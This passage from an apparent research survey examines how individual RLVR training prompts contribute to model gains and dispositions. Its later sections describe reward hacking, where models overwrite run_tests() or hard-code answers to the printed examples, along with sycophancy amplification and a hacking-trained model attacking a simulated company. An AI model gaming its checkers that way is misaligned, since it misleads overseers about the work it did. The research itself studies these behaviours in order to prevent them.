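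Both filters are crude compared with the scores in this field, which is an advantage when the model keeps changing. A prompt that has become easy usually stays easy, so a rule for dropping mastered prompts needs little updating, unlike a score that favours pass rates near 50%. The CircuitLens score is computed once, from the model before training. If one method's scores are updated during training and another's are not, a comparison between them measures the effect of updating as well as the quality of the scores.

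A speed-up may disappear once researchers count the work needed to score the prompts, such as CROPI's scoring time or the full training run needed for the historical-variance ranking. In CircuitLens, the baseline pass-rate filter required 65,912 generated responses before its first training step. Speed-ups also depend on hardware. In one Prompt Replay experiment, Baroian and Berger had to double the number of GPUs that generate rollouts. Generation was then no longer the slowest part, so avoiding useless rollouts stopped saving time.

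On some models, the choice of prompts hardly affects measured training results. Baroian and Berger first tuned their method on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where every setting worked equally well. To investigate, they trained the model on the same 32 prompts at every step and compared it with a run on all 13,000. The 32 prompts did as well or better, which makes a selector's small lead on this model hard to interpret. Baroian and Berger concluded that their tuning experiments on it were invalid, and they warn against using the Qwen2.5-Math family as the only testbed. Their warning applies to a lot of the work in this field, including CircuitLens and the LIM study.

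Selection probably matters most when the set is very small. Training on a single prompt raised MATH500 scores by 9.0 to 38.4 points, depending on the prompt, so a bad draw can lose much of the possible gain, whereas a random thousand prompts will nearly always include plenty of good ones. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) study very small sets in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*. Their method, SHIFT, measures how the model's internal state changes while it reasons through a prompt once, without checking the answer. With very few training prompts, it beat other selection rules that need no training, in both mathematics and medical question answering. The advantage still depends on the score, even for very small sets, since the variance ranking did not consistently beat random prompts in *Mirage or Method?*.

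### Why a prompt's value alone is not its share of the gain

Even if a score perfectly predicted the gain from training on a prompt alone, it would not show how much that prompt contributed to a model trained on many. Wang and colleagues report the MATH500 gains from training on each of 14 prompts separately, and these add up to 421.6 points. Training on the whole pool of 1,209 prompts, which includes all 14, raised the score by 39.2 points. The untrained model scored 36%, so no training set could have raised its score by more than 64 points.

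The prompts overlap heavily in what they do for the model. A few runs on combinations of prompts make the overlap visible (best MATH500 scores, in per cent):

| Prompts added | Already in the set | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π13 | Nothing | 36.0 | 74.4 | +38.4 |
| π13 | π1 | 74.0 | 76.0 | +2.0 |
| π2 | Nothing | 36.0 | 70.6 | +34.6 |
| π2 | π1 | 74.0 | 72.8 | −1.2 |
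| π2 to π16 | π1 | 74.0 | 71.6 | −2.4 |
| The other 1,207 | π1 and π13 | 76.0 | 75.2 | −0.8 |

Each result comes from a single run, with the checkpoint picked by test score, so changes of a point or two could be chance, but the fall from 38.4 to 2.0 is too large for that. The geometry problem π13 is one of the best prompts in the pool by standalone value, but it adds almost nothing once the sail problem is included.

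Learning to finish an answer in the expected form explains only part of the overlap. Measured from the format-reward run, which scored about 65%, the gains from the twelve successful prompts add up to about 47 points, while the full pool gained about 10. Much of what the better prompts teach beyond format therefore seems to be the same.

A prompt's standalone value can differ greatly from its leave-one-out value, which is its marginal value in the full pool. In an idealised case, the 1,209 prompts are interchangeable, and training on any one of them, or any combination, gains 39.2 points. Each prompt then has a standalone value of 39.2 points but a leave-one-out value of zero, because training on the other 1,208 produces the same gain.

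A third measure, the Shapley value from game theory, is the gain from adding a prompt to those already in the set, averaged over all possible orders of adding the prompts. These values add up to the gain of the full set, and interchangeable prompts have equal values. In the idealised pool, the first prompt added produces the entire 39.2-point gain and the rest add nothing. Each prompt comes first in one of every 1,209 orders, so its Shapley value is 39.2/1,209, or about 0.03 points.

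All three figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. Someone who can label only one prompt needs the standalone value, and someone pruning a dataset needs the leave-one-out value. The Shapley value suits dividing credit, for instance among people who contributed problems. As attributions, all three have weaknesses. The standalone value assigns the entire gain to every prompt, while leave-one-out assigns none to any of them, although together they produced all of it. The Shapley value divides the gain sensibly, but a share of 0.03 does not mean that the model would be 0.03 points worse without the prompt.

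The real pair of π1 and π13 behaves in much the same way. π1 adds 38.0 points if it comes first and 1.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 19.8. The Shapley value of π13 is 20.2, and the two values add up to the pair's gain of 40.0. Calculating them took three training runs. The same calculation for the 14 prompts would take 16,383 runs, one for every possible combination, and for the full pool it is infeasible without approximation.

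Noise also limits leave-one-out. A prompt's share of 0.03 points is about a sixth of one MATH500 problem. If results varied between seeds as much as they did in DataFlex-RL, detecting a difference this small would take thousands of runs with the prompt and thousands without it.

Scores that rate prompts one at a time ignore overlap between them. First-order influence is additive, so ten copies of a prompt receive ten times the predicted gain of one, even if the model can learn nothing more after the first copy. The prompts that Zhu and colleagues selected by influence for GSM8K were unusually similar to one another, so such redundancy is likely. Their selection still beat a random tenth of the data, so its relevance to the target must have outweighed any loss from overlap. Repeating the selection with near-duplicates removed would show how much overlap reduced the gain from training. The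 diversity bonus in GPS improved results, which suggests that overlap can reduce that gain.

Removing prompts in groups partly solves the problem. If twenty near-copies of the egg problem each have a leave-one-out value of zero, removing all twenty can still show what they contribute together, and a larger effect takes far fewer runs to detect. However, the result applies to a kind of prompt instead of a single one, and it depends on grouping the right prompts. If the model can learn the same thing from the rest of the pool, even the group's value will be close to zero.

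## Whether a prompt's value extends to dispositions

Training sets with nearly the same effect on a model's capability can differ in their effect on a disposition. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had almost the same average score after training on the sail problem (π1), the geometry problem (π13) or the full pool. Wang and colleagues also counted the test answers containing "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate", words the model often used when it went back over its work. The count rose during training on either single problem and fell slightly during training on the full pool.

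### How much the word counts show

The measure is crude because a model can write "let me recheck" and then repeat its previous line, or it can check an answer by substitution without using any of the three words. The counts come from one model, with no reported repeats over random seeds. The untrained model already used these words, so training changed how often the habit appeared but did not create it.

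Response length may confound this count, because a longer answer can contain a given word more times. On the full pool, the count fell along with response length. In the single-problem runs, the count rose most after about step 1,250, and the model's responses to its training problem grew much longer after about step 1,300 for π1 and step 1,700 for π13. A count per thousand tokens of test answers would show whether the model rechecked more often or just wrote more.

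The timing also suggests that rechecking did not cause most of the accuracy gain. By step 100, the π1 run was already within 3.4 points of its best average, but rechecking did not rise steeply until more than 1,100 steps later, shortly before the model's answers to its training problem began to break down. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as more complex reasoning, but it could equally be an early effect of overfitting.

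The comparison is also between one problem and a pool of many that includes both π1 and π13, so it can't show that π1 encourages rechecking more than some other problem would. Wang and colleagues trained on fourteen problems separately, so counting the same words in the other twelve runs would be a simple test. For now, the clearest sign that the choice of problem matters is that a model trained on the geometry problem from an earlier section learned to answer without showing any work.

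### Habits that accompany right answers

A short derivation shows how two prompts with the same reward variance could teach different habits. It describes an idealised model and is not an experimental result. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable weight for every possible response to a prompt. A natural-gradient update limits how far the response probabilities move, whereas an ordinary update limits how far the weights move. In this model, it multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the response's reward and η is the step size. Let b be 1 for a response that rechecks and 0 for any other. After a small step, the share of responses that recheck changes by approximately

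η × (mean of b × r − mean of b × mean of r) = η × Cov(b, r)

If four of eight rollouts are right on each of two prompts, both prompts have a reward variance of 0.25 and get the same variance score. Suppose three right rollouts and one wrong one recheck on the first prompt. The mean of b × r is then 3/8 and the means of b and r are both 1/2, so the covariance is 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125. If two right rollouts and two wrong ones recheck on the second prompt, the covariance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. With a step size of 0.1, rechecking rises from 50% to about 51.25% on the first prompt and stays at 50% on the second.

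For right-or-wrong rewards, the covariance splits into two factors:

Cov(b, r) = p(1 − p) × (share of right answers that recheck − share of wrong answers that recheck)

The first factor is the reward variance. If it is zero, training on the prompt cannot change any habit through the reward. The second factor determines the direction of the change, which a variance score does not measure. If one right rollout and three wrong ones had rechecked, the covariance would have been −0.125 and training would have made rechecking less common.

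The same formula explains why variance is a reasonable guide to capability. If the "habit" is answering correctly, b equals r, the second factor is 1, and the covariance is the reward variance, p(1 − p).

Training reinforces habits that accompany right answers, even if they don't help produce them, because every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. For example, rechecking might be more common in right answers because it catches mistakes, or because the model tends to recheck when it has already solved the problem. Training reinforces it equally in both cases.

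Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact version of this result for training that balances reward against staying close to the starting model. If s measures how strongly training favours reward, the share of responses with the habit changes by

Cov(b, e^(sr)) / mean of e^(sr)

When rewards can take many values, a few responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change as s grows. This can't happen with right-or-wrong rewards, because e^(sr) takes only two values, so its covariance with b always has the same sign as Cov(b, r). As s grows without limit, the model gives only right answers, and it rechecks in the same share of them as it did among its right answers at the start, which is 75% for the first example prompt.

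The word counts do not fit this idealised account well. In the account, a habit stops changing once the model has mastered the prompt, but the model had nearly mastered π1 and π13 by step 100, and rechecking rose most after step 1,250. The entropy term in the loss may explain this better, since the model's output entropy rose at about the same time as the length of its training responses. Wang and colleagues also trained on π1 without that term, so counting the same words in that run's answers would test this explanation.

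The covariance is also hard to measure from one group of rollouts. Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, four recheck, and rechecking is independent of being right. At least three of the four right rollouts will recheck in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 24%, so the difference between the two example prompts could easily be due to chance. If right rollouts recheck ten percentage points more often than wrong ones, the covariance is 0.025, and it takes about 400 rollouts to put that two standard errors above zero. Averaging the covariance over many prompts takes far fewer rollouts per prompt, but it gives a prediction only for the set, not for each prompt.

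### A test on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested a related prediction about sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief the user has stated or implied. For each prompt, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

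They then divided the prompts by which kind of response had scored higher. A model wrote N responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The measurement predicted the direction of the change even though it used responses from a different model.

This is good evidence that a prompt-level statistic can predict whether selecting responses by reward will make a behaviour more or less common on that prompt. But choosing among finished responses does not change the model, so the test cannot show whether the behaviour would spread to other prompts. The rewards also came from models of human preferences. Shapira and colleagues regard a similar bias in a verifiable reward as a fault in its specification. That is reasonable for sycophancy, but a habit such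 as rechecking can vary with correctness even when the checker is perfect.

### Influence on a behaviour

The covariance formula describes a habit only on the prompt being trained on, because the idealised model gives each prompt its own weights and training on one doesn't affect the others. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned on one can carry over to others and become a disposition. Influence scores are meant to capture this transfer.

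The influence formula can be applied to a disposition, such as rechecking, by changing only the target gradient. For accuracy, Zhu and colleagues calculate this gradient by multiplying each response's reward by the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely, then averaging over responses to the test questions. Replacing the reward with 1 for responses that include rechecking and 0 for all others gives the gradient of the rechecking rate on those questions.

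In the two-weight example from the section on learning impact, prompt A had more influence than prompt B on an accuracy target of (1, 1), but B had more influence on a target of (1, −1), by 5 to 1. If the rechecking rate has gradient (1, −1), then B ranks above A by influence on rechecking, the reverse of their order for accuracy.

Prompt C, with gradient (6, −2), shows how selecting for accuracy could change a disposition as a side effect. Its influence on accuracy is slightly higher than A's, so a selector that uses the inner product would rank it above A. But its influence on rechecking is 8, eight times A's, so choosing C over A would slightly raise predicted accuracy while causing a large change in behaviour that the selector never measured. Because the gradients are invented, the example shows only that the two rankings can disagree, not how often they do.

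A behavioural target is also harder to measure than accuracy, because it needs a program or a second model that reliably recognises the behaviour. If the behaviour appears in 1% of responses, eight rollouts will contain no example of it 92% of the time, and the estimated gradient for that question will then be zero. CROPI's stored responses would contain no example of a behaviour that first appears during training.

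Hu and colleagues used a behavioural target in their driving simulator, tracing an agent's tendency to slow down behind another car back to its training records. The most influential records changed as the agent learned. At first they came from almost any situation, provided that slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one. Later they came mostly from situations like the target scene. Towards the end, nearly all the influence scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. Which records seem to teach a behaviour therefore depends on the stage of training, as does a prompt's value for accuracy.

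Liu and colleagues applied their method for tracing influence over several rounds to GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. A classifier rewarded the model for non-toxic responses, and the researchers removed the prompt–response records with the most harmful influence before retraining. Toxicity fell more than three times as fast as with standard training, and more than twice as fast as with the single-round filter of Hu and colleagues. The method assigned influence to individual rollouts rather than to prompts. Because the reward also measured toxicity, the experiment shows that influence can be used to speed up learning of a disposition the reward already targets, but not that it can be used to find the source of an unintended one.

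A high influence score is also a poor guide to what a training item looks like. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) tested three influence methods by retraining small GPT-2-type language models on controlled splits of their pretraining data. High-scoring examples were, on average, relevant to the linguistic pattern or fact in question, but they did not always contain it. If the same is true in RLVR, the prompts that most encourage rechecking may look unremarkable, so someone who removed only prompts that invite it could miss them.

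### Tracing reward hacking to single prompts

The closest work to a prompt score for an unintended disposition is on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They built two loopholes into the task. In one, the model can write its own version of run_tests(), the function that evaluates its solution. In the other, a program passes if it works on the examples printed in the problem, so the model can hard-code those answers.

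SimHack is a simulator that predicts how hacking will spread. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome. It samples simulated rollouts from these probabilities, weights them roughly as GRPO would, and then adjusts the probabilities on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch. The adjustments depend on two sets of numbers learned from real runs: how strongly an outcome on a given prompt affects other prompts, and how strongly each prompt responds. Their inner product plays a similar role to the inner product of gradients in an influence score, but Deng and colleagues fit it to observed behaviour.

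Prompts can then be ranked by how much reinforcing a hack on one would raise hacking on the others. The top-ranked prompt asks for the number of ways to colour a grid. The model's program contained the answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for everything else. At the start of training, clear hard-coding like this was much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate as training went on. Counting the most common failures at the start would therefore have identified the wrong behaviour.

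The simulator as a whole predicts well. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict when at least half of the larger model's rollouts would be hacks under eight training recipes not used in the fitting. The predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, so runs of the same recipe must differ a lot.

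A simulator's ranking of prompts is less certain than its forecast of their total effect. A run of 360 steps with 16 prompts per step uses each of 950 prompts only about six times, always alongside fifteen others. Many ways of dividing the credit among the prompts could therefore fit the recorded behaviour almost equally well, and the simulator can forecast the total effect without dividing the credit correctly.

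Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four orders for the training prompts, then tested these orders in real runs. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orders, and the rate of honest correct solutions before that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms. This is strong evidence that the simulator is useful for planning a run. But they don't report retraining without the top-ranked prompts, which would test whether those prompts cause more hacking than others.

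The result also makes it hard to attribute a fixed share of the hacking to each prompt. The orders drew on the same set of problems but led to very different amounts of hacking at a given step, so a prompt's effect on this disposition must depend on what the model has already trained on.

One of the baseline orders presented easy problems first, and with it hacking took over earlier than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that right answers are rare on the hard problems that come later, so hacks have less competition. The covariance formula makes this idea precise. Suppose hacks make up 10% of the responses to each of two prompts, and that the checker gives hacks and right answers the same reward:

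| | Easier prompt | Harder prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest right answers | 60% | 5% |
| Hacks | 10% | 10% |
| Reward variance | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Covariance of hacking with reward | 0.030 | 0.085 |

The harder prompt reinforces hacking almost three times as strongly, although its hacking rate is the same and its reward variance is lower. Ranking by variance would put the safer prompt first here, but only by accident. If the harder prompt had a hacking rate of 40%, its reward variance would be about 0.25 and its hacking covariance 0.22, so it would score highest on both. A checker that accepts hacks also counts them towards the measured pass rate, so a prompt can look moderately difficult because the model has learned to cheat on it.

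### Evidence from whole environments and datasets

Larger units are easier to test, because removing a whole class of data has a bigger effect than removing one prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) examined how hacking emerges when a model learns from written examples before training with RLVR. The researchers removed every hacking example from the supervised data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward, which counts only real solutions, settled at about 0.78.

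The RLVR prompts did not change, so they were not enough to produce hacking by themselves. Hacking depended on whether the model already tended to hack before training on them. A score for those prompts would have needed to account for the starting model, and the most effective data to remove came from outside the RLVR data.

The same study also tested a flat reward penalty for detected hacks, which brought hacking below 20% and let the true reward recover and keep rising. Changing the instructions in the prompt also brought hacking below 20%, but a strict wording reduced the true reward to zero and a lenient one left it near 40%. The penalty and the data filter therefore worked better than rewriting the prompts.

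*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares environments. It trains models with an established character on coding tasks that reward hacking, and trains control models for 50 steps on bug-fixing tasks where editing the tests doesn't help, because the system restores them before grading. The hacking condition has three runs per model and the control has one. This design can link a change in behaviour to a type of environment, but not to a particular prompt. The two conditions also use different tasks and different checkers, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the tasks from that of the checkers.

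Anthropic searched for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, a less obvious disposition in its production models to interpret evidence selectively in ways that justify what they are already doing. It examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its environments do not directly reward it.

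By the covariance formula, a steady rate suggests that biased reasoning had little covariance with reward on average. Some environments could still have encouraged it substantially while others discouraged it by the same amount, and only figures for each environment would show this.

Anthropic found that adding more alignment training environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out evaluation. This is a marginal value in the sense used earlier, except that it measures the effect of a set of environments on a disposition, rather than of a prompt on accuracy. Training environments can also make dispositions worse. In another Anthropic experiment, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on environments that encourage reward hacking attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of test runs, while the eight production models in the comparison, including Opus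 4.8, never did. Training environments can therefore have large effects on dispositions well outside the training tasks, but how much any one prompt within them contributes remains unknown.

### The trace of a single prompt

Training on a prompt can leave a detectable trace in a model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a developer used a particular prompt in RLVR. Tests of whether a text was used in training usually check whether the model assigns it unusually high probability. This works poorly in RLVR because the model generates its own training responses, so there is no fixed text to check.

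The DIBA method compares the trained model with the version from just before RLVR. It generates several responses to a prompt with each model, then measures how much the success rate and the probabilities of the responses have changed. On mathematics problems, DIBA reaches an AUC of around 0.8, which means that a randomly chosen training prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen unused prompt about 80% of the time. The AUC is about 0.7 on instruction-following, tool use and problems with images.

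The trace is clearest on prompts where RLVR changed the model's success rate. It can also be detected on a prompt the model never solves, if the model's way of responding has shifted. It is weakest where the earlier model already succeeded consistently, as the reward-variance account predicts.

Training on a prompt can change the model's answers to that prompt with little effect on its behaviour elsewhere. Late in the π1 run, when only the model's answers to the sail problem had broken down, an audit of that prompt would have found an enormous shift that had hardly spread. Conversely, a model can get better at a prompt by training on others like it. DIBA's policy measure also picks up these improvements, which is probably one reason its AUC is no higher than 0.8.

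DIBA therefore estimates, with some error, whether a prompt was used in training. It does not estimate how the model would behave if it had been trained without that prompt. When the training set is secret, someone who wanted to attribute a disposition to particular prompts could use DIBA to narrow down the candidates, but would still have to test them.

### How far the scores carry over

The best argument that valuations extend to dispositions is that the same updates change both capability and behaviour. A variance score can therefore at least identify prompts whose reward is unlikely to change either. Influence scores go further because their formula does not require the target to be accuracy. SimHack's success across model sizes suggests that the spread of a disposition between prompts can be regular enough to predict.

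However, overlap between prompts could be an even bigger problem for dispositions than for accuracy. If 950 programming problems have the same loophole, a model can learn to exploit it from any of them, so each one's leave-one-out value for hacking will be close to zero. The loophole is in the checker, so repairing the checker removes it from every prompt at once.

The model's existing tendencies weaken the case further. Qwen already rechecked its work before reinforcement learning, and even random rewards made it write code more often. In *Countdown-Code*, the same reinforcement learning led to very different behaviour depending on the earlier supervised data. In cases like these, a prompt mostly elicits a habit that came from somewhere else, and many other prompts could have done the same.

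The reward can also matter more than the prompt. In their work on preventing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a behaviour more common. In the earlier example with a covariance of 0.125, training with s = 1 would raise rechecking from 50% to about 62% and accuracy from 50% to 73%. Subtracting 0.47 from the reward of every response that rechecks would keep rechecking at 50%, while accuracy would still rise to 68%. The prompt and the starting model are the same in both cases, so saying that this prompt "teaches rechecking" is incomplete without specifying the reward.

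Hu and colleagues similarly found that the records that most harmed their agents' total reward typically had badly wrong advantage estimates. For example, the algorithm had scored a poor move as a good one. The same situation might have been useful with a correct estimate. In RLVR, a wrong reference answer or a faulty checker could cause the same harm, and a prompt's score would combine the effect of that fault with the effect of the problem itself.

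None of these studies selects RLVR prompts by a score, retrains without them and measures an unintended disposition on other prompts. None tests whether a prompt's score predicts a shift in the model's broader persona either. The claim that prompt valuations extend to dispositions therefore rests on derivations and on experiments with rollouts, orderings or whole environments. A score with a behavioural target seems likely to be somewhat informative about dispositions, since the mechanism is the same as for accuracy. Today's accuracy and variance scores seem much less likely to be, because they leave out the factor that determines the direction of the change.

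Existing tools are enough for a first test. For reward hacking, researchers could remove the fifty prompts that SimHack ranks highest in one set of training runs, and remove fifty others with the same pass rate and initial hacking rate in a second set. If the ranking is right, hacking should take over later in the first set than in the second. Because the timing varies widely between runs, each set would need at least ten seeds. For rechecking, researchers could train on single prompts that have equal pass rates but different covariances, measured from several hundred rollouts each, and count how often per thousand tokens the model rechecks on new problems.
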